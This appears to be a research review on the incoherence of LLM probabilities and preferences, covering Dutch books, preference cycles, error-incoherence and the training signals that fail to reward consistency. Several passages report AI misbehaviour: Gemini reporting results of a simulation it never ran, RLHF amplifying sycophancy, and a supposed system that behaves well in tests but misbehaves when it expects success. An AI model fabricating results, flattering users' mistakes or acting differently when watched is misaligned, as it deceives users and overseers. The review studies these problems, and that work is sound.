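GPT-OSS-120B did worse when the questions were more logically connected. Andrews and Sarkar asked it about two stocks separately and then about combinations, such as both stocks falling sharply on the same day. Adding the combinations raised the arbitrage profit by 0.0024, which is more than the average arbitrage profit on the simpler questions.

A larger set of questions can never lower the arbitrage profit, because the bettor can ignore the extra ones. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of the same size. In some sets the combinations added up exactly to one of the simpler events, while in others they were spread over several events, which left fewer such constraints. The profit was higher for the more closely connected sets, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. A real forecasting agent would face many more connections, since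 a single question about inflation bears on questions about interest rates, house prices and elections.

Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could raise the profit about tenfold. Two of the most damaging came from a user who claimed to know little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%, and a user who was feeling optimistic. Even a mention of morning coffee, or of a phone battery at 70%, made the forecasts significantly less coherent. The remarks with numbers plausibly pull every answer towards 70%, so that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to more than one. A bettor who writes the prompts could use this deliberately, much as a dealer could use position bias.

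Random variation isn't the main cause of the incoherence, at least for this model. When Andrews and Sarkar repeated each question five times, 95% of the answers were identical all five times, and averaging them improved coherence only a little. But when they put all 14 questions in a single prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared, leaving about as much as rounding would produce.

Andrews and Sarkar point out that these profits measure inconsistency, because nobody could trade on the forecasts. They tested the effects of context and extra questions only on GPT-OSS-120B, and only for stock returns, so other models may respond differently.

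### Separate chats and shared ones

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast between separate and joint questions on a different subject. They took forecasting questions about politics, technology and markets and tested three rules:

- An event and its opposite should have probabilities that add up to one.
- A less demanding event should be at least as likely as a more demanding one that implies it.
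- Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.

They tried ten scenarios for each rule on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and an older model, Qwen 2.5 32B. When each question went to a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. These are some of Gemini's answers, with the gain for a bettor who trades one $1 ticket on each event:

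| Pair of events | Stated probabilities | Bettor's certain gain |
|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election; someone who is not a Democrat wins | 50%, 55% | 5 cents |
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026; it does not | 35%, 88% | 23 cents |
| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026; at least 75% | 60%, 80% | At least 20 cents |
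| A conflict between India and Pakistan kills at least 1,000 people before 2027; the death toll reaches four figures | 3%, 10% | 7 cents |

When the models could see their earlier questions and answers in the same chat, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a set of beliefs that persists between conversations.

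The violation rates count any departure from the rules, however small, so they don't measure how much a bettor could win. A few of the scenarios are also debatable. One treats a court blocking postal voting restrictions as the same event as a court striking them down, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70% and 60% to that pair may be consistent. The pairs in the table don't have this problem.

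Consistency within a chat is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 35% only has to subtract it from 100% to answer the opposite question consistently. This protects it against a bettor but doesn't make the 35% any better founded. The protection also works only if the agent can see its earlier answers. A company that uses one model to quote prices to thousands of customers in separate sessions recreates the conditions that produced the frequent violations, and a bettor can open as many sessions as he likes.

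In another experiment, Filbry and colleagues gave models descriptions of fictional proteins and test results for a sample, then asked for the probability that the sample was each protein. The right answer follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each protein's prior probability by the probability of the test results if the sample were that protein, then rescales the products to add up to one. In one case, Gemma 4 31B without reasoning gave 64% to the leading candidate and 36% to the next, when the correct figures were 97% and 3%. With reasoning, it gave exactly the correct figures.

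In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so a solver has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but couldn't run code, and it reported results from a simulation it had never run. It gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. Once it could run Python, it came within about 1.5 percentage points on all four candidates. Reasoning and better tools greatly improved the models' answers here, but mostly by improving their arithmetic. Correcting ordinary calculation mistakes doesn't make a model give matching answers in two separate chats.

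### Betting against a stated belief

A bettor can exploit a model's stated probabilities only if those probabilities predict which bets it will accept. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested this with 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They asked seven models for the probability of each event, then separately gave them a market price and asked them to bet up to $100.

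If a model puts an event at 60% and the market puts it at 45%, the model should bet on "yes". Betting on "no" means paying 55 cents for a ticket that is worth 40 cents by the model's own estimate. No model bet on the side favoured by its stated probability more than 79% of the time in any version of the experiment. In many versions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini bet on the other side more than half the time.

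The models could generally work out a bet. When the market offered favourable odds on one side of a fair coin toss, all but the smaller Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side. GPT-4o and the two Gemini models also got the size of the bet exactly right. The models' choices were fairly consistent too. Pal and colleagues tested each model with two goals, winning as much as possible on average and a more cautious one, and found a correlation of about 85% to 90% between its choices of side under the two.

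Another explanation, suggested by that stability, is that the bets may follow a second, more considered estimate. The example prompt in the paper tells the model to form its own estimate before betting and lets it reason first, while one of the two ways of measuring its belief allows only a single letter as an answer. But the single-letter answers can't explain all of the mismatch, because it remained when the models stated their probability in words after an analysis. The paper also describes the prompt inconsistently. According to the main text, it tells models that the market is fair, but the printed example tells them that the market is inefficient.

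Stronger models' bets fitted their beliefs only somewhat better. The rank correlation between forecasting performance and this fit ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 across versions of the experiment. With seven models, even 0.64 could easily be due to chance. When models gave single-letter answers, the better-calibrated ones, whose probabilities more closely matched how often events happened, tended to bet less in line with their beliefs.

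Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong, to see whether they would defend the ones they were most confident about. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mostly did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the seven, was much less consistent, and on difficult science questions it was slightly more likely to keep the answers it was less sure of. This inconsistency could matter more than incoherent probabilities for an agent in a negotiation, because anyone can tell the agent it is wrong.

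### Actions that contain more information than the stated probability

Pal and colleagues gave the models a goal and compared their bets with the best ones for that goal. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave models medical cases and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability that the patient had a condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Their method tests beliefs against actions, and its only assumption about a model's preferences is that they depend solely on the action and the patient's true condition.

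Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% probability of heart disease, but diagnoses it in the first group and rules it out in the second. If the model's belief is 30% for everyone, heart disease should be equally common in both groups. If it is more common in the first, the model's decisions reflect information that its stated probability leaves out.

This happened in all 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks, though the effect was usually small for the stronger models. Using the decision as well as the stated probability to predict the patient's condition reduced the error by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, but by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. In a second test, the models should have shifted towards actions that suit a sick patient as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, and clearly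 went against this in only one.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of the beliefs behind their actions, especially in highly capable models. These results are more encouraging than those of Pal and colleagues, but they don't contradict them, because the tests have different standards. A model passes Yamin and colleagues' tests if any stable set of aims would explain its decisions, while Pal and colleagues' test required it to bet in line with one particular aim.

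Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with each other. If a third of patients smoke, and a model puts the risk at 50% for smokers and 20% for everyone else, it should put the overall risk at 30%. The models' figures usually departed from this rule by much more than those of a simple statistical model trained on the data, and no language model was consistently the best. Models that acted in line with their stated beliefs did not necessarily have coherent beliefs.

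A gap between an agent's words and actions can hinder someone trying to exploit it as well as help him. He might find that the agent's stated probabilities add up to 123%, but that it won't buy both tickets because its decisions depend on something other than those numbers. An estimate of losses based on stated probabilities could therefore be too high, or too low if the agent accepts bad bets that those probabilities would rule out.

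### Errors that differ from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how a model's mistakes vary when it attempts the same task many times. They divide the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

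Error-incoherence is variance's share of total error, so it can rise while a model gets better. Suppose the right answer is 100 and an older model answers 110 half the time and 130 the other half. Its average is 120, so its squared bias is 400, its variance is 100, and its error-incoherence is 20%. A newer model answers 95 half the time and 115 the other half. Its squared bias is only 25 and its variance is still 100, so its total error is 125, down from 500. Its error-incoherence is 80% because its consistent error has shrunk, though its answers are no more erratic than the older model's.

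Hägele and colleagues usually took at least 30 samples per question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula based on the probability given to each answer, and for programming they recorded which tests the code passed in each run.

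The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain this. To check, the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than the median for that question had clearly higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that an attempt has gone wrong, rather than the cause.

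In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion weights, larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy. They conclude that scale alone probably won't eliminate this kind of inconsistency, and that failures of very capable systems may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

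Combining several attempts reduces the variance. If the newer model in the example averaged four independent answers, its variance would fall from 100 to 25 and its error-incoherence from 80% to 50%. But once an agent has taken an action, such as sending a payment, it can't average that action with the alternatives.

### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

Soon after the paper appeared, RobertM's LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected that the paper's technical definition of incoherence is uninteresting, and that the paper and its publicity switch between that definition and the ordinary meaning of the word. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent doesn't pursue any consistent goal. But an agent with a clear goal can have high error-incoherence if it is bad at a difficult task, like an archer who always aims at the target but whose arrows land all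 around it.

This criticism seems right. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR website calls the measure "incoherence", while the current version of the paper now calls it "error-incoherence". The blog post by Hägele and colleagues also contrasts incoherence with systematic misalignment, which makes it hard not to read the word in its ordinary sense.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiment on reasoning length doesn't settle the paper's conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies, so a single number hides what someone would need to know to fix the problem.

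Another objection was that the paper assumes away AI systems that secretly pursue a goal of their own. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that such a system would show up as bias, because it would keep producing one particular outcome its developers didn't want. He also explained that the measure is undefined until someone specifies an objective to compare the results with. His first reply works if the system fails in the same way in each run. A system that behaved well in tests and misbehaved only when it expected to succeed would look less consistent, and might produce no errors to analyse until it was too late.

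Variation between runs is also less of a problem for some types of question than others. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models questions chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. The frontier models rarely contradicted themselves. But contradictions were common in models that researchers had fine-tuned on a narrow task to create an unusual trait to study, and some of these models took incompatible positions on AI safety. Further training therefore doesn't always make a model more consistent, even when it teaches the model what its developers wanted.

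### How cycles can fall while these inconsistencies remain

This is consistent with the finding that more capable models have fewer preference cycles, because cycle probability could fall to zero without any change in arbitrage profit. Ranking events by the probabilities a model gives them can never produce a cycle, even if those probabilities are inconsistent. For example, the probabilities 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 put the three ranges of stock returns in a clear order, but a bettor can still profit from them.

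Error-incoherence is further removed from cycles, because it can be measured only on questions with a right answer. Whether a model should prefer a kayak to a horse has no right answer, so nobody can divide its choice into bias and variance. On questions that do have a right answer, a model's choices could become steadier while variance made up a growing share of its remaining errors.

Error-incoherence also doesn't measure exploitability, and it can make an agent with a strict preference cycle look hard to exploit. Suppose the agent that pays 3 units to trade from A to C to B and back to A does so every time. Its losses have no variance, so its error-incoherence is zero when measured against an agent that keeps its money, even though a trader can take 3 units from it whenever he likes. An agent that accepts each trade only half the time has higher error-incoherence but completes the cycle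 in only one attempt out of eight.

Comparisons across models suggest that consistency often improves with capability, but at different rates for different kinds of inconsistency. In the experiments on probability, consistency differs most between questions that a model sees together and questions that it sees separately, and a more capable model doesn't automatically gain access to its other conversations. To measure how much money an agent loses this way, a researcher would have to let it quote prices in many separate sessions and pay a bettor to profit from the differences.

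## Training signals that do not reward consistency

To remove inconsistencies between separate sessions, a developer would need a training signal that gets worse when those inconsistencies occur. Prediction loss, human ratings and task rewards often do not get worse in these cases. A model can improve on each of them while remaining just as easy for a dealer to exploit, or becoming easier.

### Predicting people who disagree

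Next-token prediction rewards a model for continuing text as its writers did, whether or not they chose well. The forum post *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* gives the example of a language model that learns chess by predicting recorded moves, and gets the same reward whether it wins or loses. If players usually blunder in some position, the model is rewarded most for predicting the blunder.

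The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that next-word predictors are bound to be exploitable. In his main example, a model divides its probability among four rankings of three options:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

When asked to choose between A and B, the model gives A a probability of 0.6, because the first and third rankings put A above B. It likewise gives B 0.6 against C, and C 0.6 against A. If it always outputs its most probable answer, it has a strict preference cycle, even though each of the four rankings is consistent.

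If these probabilities match how often writers hold each ranking, a model that keeps the cycle has a lower prediction loss. On the choice between C and A, a model that gives C a probability of 0.6, its true frequency, has an average loss of about 0.67. If it broke the cycle by giving C only 0.4, its loss would rise to about 0.75.

Goldstein constructs a Dutch book in a similar way. A and B are events that can't both happen, and the model is unsure which of three sets of probabilities is right:

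| Model's confidence in this set | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model's most probable answers are 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B", because the second and third sets both give 30% for "A or B". At those prices, it will buy $100 tickets on A and on B for $70 in total and sell a $100 ticket on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would average the three sets and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, which are consistent.

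The examples work, but they don't show that every next-word predictor has such a cycle. Goldstein says a model will have one if it spreads its probability over enough rankings and its answers to related questions reflect one underlying view. But a model that gives 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C, 0.3 to A, C, B and 0.3 to B, A, C prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, which is not a cycle. If every way of dividing probability among the six possible rankings were equally likely, only one in sixteen would produce a cycle. A model that compares hundreds of options probably has some cycles, but how many is an empirical question.

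If the model instead samples its answers at random, it can produce cycles more easily, but some will be only noise.

Goldstein sets reinforcement learning aside in a footnote because a model trained that way still chooses words by their probabilities. This reason seems insufficient. He expects the probabilities to stay spread out partly because a spread-out prediction fits varied text best. But a task reward doesn't depend on fitting the text, so a model can learn to give the best-rewarded answer almost every time. Whether its answers are then consistent depends on the rewards, and next-word prediction doesn't rule out consistency.

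Reasoning before answering can also help. The model could write down the three sets of probabilities and average them, as a person would, after which it would almost certainly answer 21%. But it also samples the reasoning, so in another session it might write down different possibilities and reach a different answer.

A tool can rule out the preference cycle. Suppose the agent that buys laptops keeps a file with one score for each laptop and uses a program that compares two laptops and returns the one with the higher score. Numbers have an order, so the program can't produce a cycle, and the model only has to copy the result. This protects the agent across sessions as long as every session uses the same file and a dealer can't persuade the agent to change the scores.

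Goldstein accepts that a model that sees its earlier answers can avoid losses from money pumps. He also suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from a hostile AI, and that keeping conversations short might make this easier. His argument is therefore strongest for a model that was trained only on text and answers each question in a fresh session, without tools. It gives a good reason not to expect better prediction alone to remove cyclic preferences.

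### Raters who disagree in a circle

Developers usually turn human comparisons into a reward with the Bradley–Terry model. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives the standard version, in which each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a score *r*(*x*, *y*) and the share of raters who prefer *y* to *y′* is

*P*(*y* over *y′*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*)))).

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that scores 0.69 higher than another is preferred in two-thirds of comparisons. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the formula can't represent a cycle, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, because each response has only one score.

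Suppose three people rate a brief, a detailed and a cautious reply to the same request:

| Rater | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Brief | Detailed | Cautious |
| Ben | Detailed | Cautious | Brief |
| Chloe | Cautious | Brief | Detailed |

As on the company board in Bales's example, individuals with consistent preferences produce a majority cycle. Brief beats detailed, detailed beats cautious, and cautious beats brief, each by two votes to one. To fit these votes, each reply would have to score 0.69 more than the one it beats, for a total of about 2.08 around the cycle. But the score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The formula's best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts a tie in every comparison.

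According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), majority preferences must contain a cycle whenever no response beats all the others by majority vote, though a cycle can also exist when one response beats all the others.

Nash learning drops the single scale. It trains a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer, then treats training as a game between two policies, each of which tries to produce the response that people like better. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the idea to image generators, writes the quantity that policy *p*₁ raises and policy *p*₂ lowers as

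*J*(*p*₁, *p*₂) = *P*(*p*₁ beats *p*₂) − τ KL(*p*₁ ∥ *p*_ref) + τ KL(*p*₂ ∥ *p*_ref).

KL measures how far a policy has moved from the original model, *p*_ref, and τ sets the penalty for moving. At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can do better by changing while the other stays the same. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the solution to such a game is a mixed policy, which exists even when preferences are cyclic. In the example with three raters, if there is no penalty, this policy gives each reply a third of the time, and no other policy beats it more than half the time.

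This represents the raters more faithfully, but it doesn't make an agent's choices consistent. Neither does Bradley–Terry, which requires a consistent order only among responses to the same prompt. "Should I buy laptop A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" are three different prompts, each scored on its own scale. If majorities of the same three people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the reward model can score the majority answer to each question 0.69 higher than the alternative without contradiction.

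Training on that reward can make the cycle stronger. According to Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, if training with the usual penalty ran to its ideal end, the probability of each response would be

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_base(*y* | *x*) · e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*)),

where π_base is the model before this stage and β sets how strongly training pursues the reward. If the model starts out choosing between laptops by coin toss, β = 1 makes it give the majority answer 67% of the time, and β = 5 makes it do so 97% of the time. A dealer who offered each swap once would complete the circle in 30% of attempts in the first case and 91% in the second. The model with the higher reward is easier to exploit. Without a penalty, Nash learning would go further and give the majority answer to each question every time.

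A trained model may keep a preference cycle it already had, even when the reward comes from one consistent ranking. Suppose the original model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 75% of the time. The reward for A is 0.5 higher than for B, and the reward for B is 0.5 higher than for C, so the reward for A is 1 higher than for C. With β = 1, the trained model chooses A over B and B over C 83% of the time, but it still chooses C over A 52% of the time. Doubling β would break the cycle, because the model would then choose C over A only 29% of the time.

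### Ratings that reward agreement

Shapira and colleagues used the same formula to explain sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. Suppose a model agrees with a certain mistake 20% of the time before training, and the reward model scores agreement 1 point higher than correction. Training with β = 1 raises the rate to 40%, and β = 2 raises it to 65%. If the model had agreed only once in 1,000 attempts, β = 1 would raise the rate to only about three in 1,000, so a model that rarely agrees with a mistake before training is less susceptible.

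Shapira and colleagues measured how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

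They also had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. Overall, the model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning on ratings than before it.

These figures describe publicly available reward models, so they don't measure how often commercial chatbots agree with mistakes. The reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts. But a seller could look for the claims that an agent tends to accept. The seller might say that laptop B is obviously a better deal than A, and a week later that A is obviously better than B. An agent that agreed and swapped laptops both times would pay two fees and end up with the laptop it started with.

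Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because a supportive answer may feel better or because they may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, as happens when a company trains on its users' feedback. They also calculate the smallest penalty for agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but they haven't tested it in training.

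### Answers scored one at a time

Gemini contradicted itself about a blockade of Taiwan in two separate chats, but a rater who saw only one of the answers would have had no reason to mark it down. When raters compare two answers, both respond to the same prompt. The usual training signals add up scores for individual responses or attempts, so the total does not depend on whether answers from two unrelated sessions are consistent.

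A training signal can still make a model more consistent without checking for consistency if the questions have right answers. Correct answers to two questions can't contradict each other, so training that makes each answer more accurate will tend to make them agree. This may be why Chawla and colleagues found the newer Qwen model far more consistent about city populations than about moral dilemmas. Training for accuracy doesn't help in this way when a model chooses between two laptops that would both do the job, because neither choice is wrong.

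### Where the biases originate

Researchers have tried to find out which stage of training produces human-like biases. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) tested models for three of them. The certainty effect is a preference for sure gains that can violate the independence axiom. Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. In the decoy effect, adding an inferior option changes the choice between the other two.

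Instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and responses, often made these biases stronger. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum, the score of Google's T5 model rose from 0.09 to 0.17 for the certainty effect and from −0.03 to 0.50 on one measure of belief bias. These increases suggested that the examples might be the source.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested that explanation with two pretrained models, T5 and OLMo, whose developers had used different instruction data. They trained each model separately on each dataset, using three random seeds per combination, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model.

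The models' bias patterns depended more on which pretrained model they came from than on which instruction data they were trained on. If the instruction data had caused the biases, models trained on the same data should have had similar patterns. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well a grouping separated the patterns, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. The same contrast appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

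Even 0.104 is a weak separation, so the pretrained model explains only part of the pattern. T5 and OLMo differ in both architecture and training text. Before instruction tuning, the original OLMo model showed almost no certainty effect or belief bias. Afterwards, its scores were clearly non-zero, and some were in the opposite direction to the human bias. So it is probably more accurate to say that pretraining largely determines which biases instruction tuning brings out.

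Itzhak and colleagues tested small, older models, and for T5 and OLMo they trained only a limited set of added weights. Instruction tuning also uses prediction loss, so their experiment doesn't test what a task reward would do, but it does show that an inconsistency can persist through a complete change of instruction data when neither dataset penalises it.

### Rewards for correct answers

Qian and He, in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, come closer to testing task rewards. They had models answer each question many times, usually 64, and measured the difference between the best answer's value and the average value, which they call "rational value risk". If a model gets a maths problem right in 40 of 64 attempts, the best answer is worth 1 and the average is 0.625, so the rational value risk is 0.375.

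They measured this gap after three successive stages in the training of Tülu 3 8B, an open model. Its developers trained it first on example responses, then on human or AI preferences between responses, and finally with rewards for answers that a program could check.

| Task | After examples | After preferences | After checked rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Competition maths | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
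| Programming | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Open-ended requests | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Each stage reduced the gap without eliminating it. On school maths, the best of the 64 answers was almost always right at every stage, while average accuracy rose from 59% to 86%. So training mainly made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. Checked rewards helped most with programming and made little difference elsewhere.

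For the 70-billion-weight version on a harder set of recent competition problems, the gap rose from 0.26 after training on examples to 0.34 after training with checked rewards. Performance improved over the same period, with average accuracy rising from about 2% to 6% and the share of problems solved at least once rising from about 28% to 40%. Chance could account for the wider gap, because the problem set is small and the published error margins, available for some models, are about 0.1 either way.

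"Irrationality" seems too strong a word for this gap. The best answer is the one that a marker who knows the solution would pick, and a model that solves a problem once in 64 attempts may be unable to tell which attempt was right. The gap shrank considerably on tasks where the model could identify a good answer by majority vote among its own attempts. With 32 votes, Tülu 3 8B's gap on competition maths fell below 0.10.

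Like error-incoherence, the measure would miss an agent that followed a dealer's cycle of trades the same way every time. Qian and He's results are evidence that task rewards reduce ordinary unreliability, which might make an agent harder or easier for a dealer to exploit, depending on what the agent reliably does.

### The same payoffs in other words

Models that have finished all these stages can still change their choices when someone describes the same payoffs differently. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money between themselves and another player. Most favoured equal splits, and their estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than experiments usually find in people. But when the researchers rewrote the prompt to hide the social setting, the models moved towards keeping more for themselves.

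A newsletter article, also called *What Do LLMs Want?*, describes one of these rewrites. Instead of two players sharing money, the prompt described a currency trader offering a discount to an institutional buyer, and the models kept almost everything.

Sharing with a partner and bargaining with a client isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a person might do both. Instructions can help settle which goals apply. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models that received explicit priorities broadly followed them both in games and in answers to direct questions. Without instructions, the games and the questions gave different estimates of the models' preferences. But a purchasing agent often relies on the seller's description of the negotiation. A seller who describes it as two partners sharing the proceeds might get half of a gain that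 the agent would otherwise have kept.

Rewording a problem doesn't always shift a model's choices in a predictable direction. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested five descriptions of the same auction payoffs, including one that presented every outcome as a gain. The results were noisy, and none of the descriptions consistently improved the models' play.

Cook and colleagues also gave models a job-search task in which they had to accept a wage offer or wait for a better one. They used these decisions to estimate how much weight a model gave to future pay. They found the decisions harder to explain by any stable preference than the choices models made in the simple sharing games. An agent that makes a long series of linked choices may therefore be less consistent than one-off questions suggest.

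### Long tasks as an indirect test

Reinforcement learning on long tasks might reward consistency, because it scores many linked decisions together. Suppose an agent writes ten parts of a program, and the program works only if all ten use the same units. If the agent independently chooses metric for each part 90% of the time, the program works in about 35% of attempts. If it chooses metric 99% of the time, the program works in about 90%. The agent gets the same reward whether it uses metric or imperial throughout, but its average reward is much higher if it consistently uses one.

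Training can even reward consistency across separate sessions. For example, if several copies of an agent work on parts of one project and share the final score, they lose reward when their decisions conflict. Rewards like these could produce the general habit of consistency that the argument from varied competence predicts.

This is the best reason to expect task rewards to succeed where prediction and ratings don't. Qian and He didn't test it, because they used maths and programming problems much shorter than a project of this kind and measured the quality of final answers instead of consistency between choices.

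The agent could also earn the same reward without forming stable preferences. In the programming example, it only has to copy the units from the parts it has already written. Instances of the agent that share a project can do the same by reading each other's notes. As in the earlier model of competing pressures, training will tend to strengthen whichever solution the agent already uses to some extent, and models are good at following what is in their context. When a dealer opens a new session, the agent has no earlier work to copy unless its owner has it keep records of its trades.

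## Experiments that train for or against consistency

Comparing finished models can't establish whether training for competence made them more consistent, because the models differ in many other ways. Researchers can get better evidence of the cause by changing how they train or prompt a model and checking whether its inconsistencies change. Some have tried to remove inconsistencies this way, while others have trained agents to violate the completeness axiom to see whether the agents could still perform their tasks.

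### A penalty for inconsistent shopping

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes adding a penalty for inconsistency to a model's training, but doesn't test the idea. A developer would invent choice problems, collect the model's answers, calculate how far they are from fitting any consistent set of probabilities or preferences, and train the model to reduce that distance. The problems don't need right answers, so the developer could generate any number of them.

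One of Andrews's three penalties is the arbitrage profit on a model's stated probabilities. Another checks whether a model's investments fit a single set of beliefs and a single utility function. The remaining one applies to shopping. Suppose an agent spends $10 a day on fruit for an office:

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | What the agent buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
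| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 oranges | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 oranges | $8 |

On Monday the agent could have bought Tuesday's basket and had $2 left over, so it seems to prefer Monday's basket. But on Tuesday it could have bought Monday's basket and also had $2 left over, so it seems to prefer Tuesday's. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit fits both choices. If the agent had bought each basket on the other day, it would have ended up with the same fruit and $4 more.

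Andrews measures the contradiction with an index from economics. Under this index, the agent counts as preferring its basket to another only if the other would have cost at most a fraction *e* of what the agent spent. When *e* is 1, both comparisons count and contradict each other. The contradiction disappears once *e* falls to 0.8, because 80% of $10 is $8, the price of the other basket. The index is therefore 0.8, and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

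The penalty would be zero if the agent bought only apples every day, or only whichever fruit was cheaper, whatever people in the office wanted to eat. Andrews accepts that developers would still need training signals other than consistency. He also considers penalising the amount of money a trader could extract, which measures exploitation more directly. But a tiny change in the agent's basket can make that amount jump, which is inconvenient for training.

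This penalty may have little to correct in simple cases. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on the index in a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, which tested it with only two goods at a time. He expects richer choices to reveal more violations. Andrews also suggests describing the same problem in several ways and penalising the model if its choices conflict. That would address the weakness of ordinary training signals, which don't compare answers to separate prompts.

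### Correcting answers and teaching probability

A developer could instead correct a model's answers after it produces them. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) take this approach to Dutch books and money pumps, according to Andrews. Correcting the answers could protect the model's owner, since a dealer would see only the corrected versions, but it would not make the model more consistent. The program making the corrections would also need access to every session in which a dealer might make offers, because it can reconcile only the answers it has collected.

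Making a model's probabilities consistent can make individual answers worse. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) tried the simplest correction on a small model, moving its probabilities to the nearest consistent set. This raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on pairs of a statement and its negation, but lowered it by about 3 points on pairs that worded the same statement in two ways. Suppose a model gives a true statement a 55% probability in one wording and 35% in another. Averaging both to 45% reduces the total squared error but turns one correct verdict into a wrong one.

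Prompts can also affect consistency. Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B a count of how many of a stock's last 60 returns fell in each range, and its forecasts became more coherent. When they instead told it to count the returns itself, start from those proportions and then apply its judgment, its forecasts became much less coherent. Adding a recent headline about the company, which a good forecaster would want to know, also made the forecasts less coherent.

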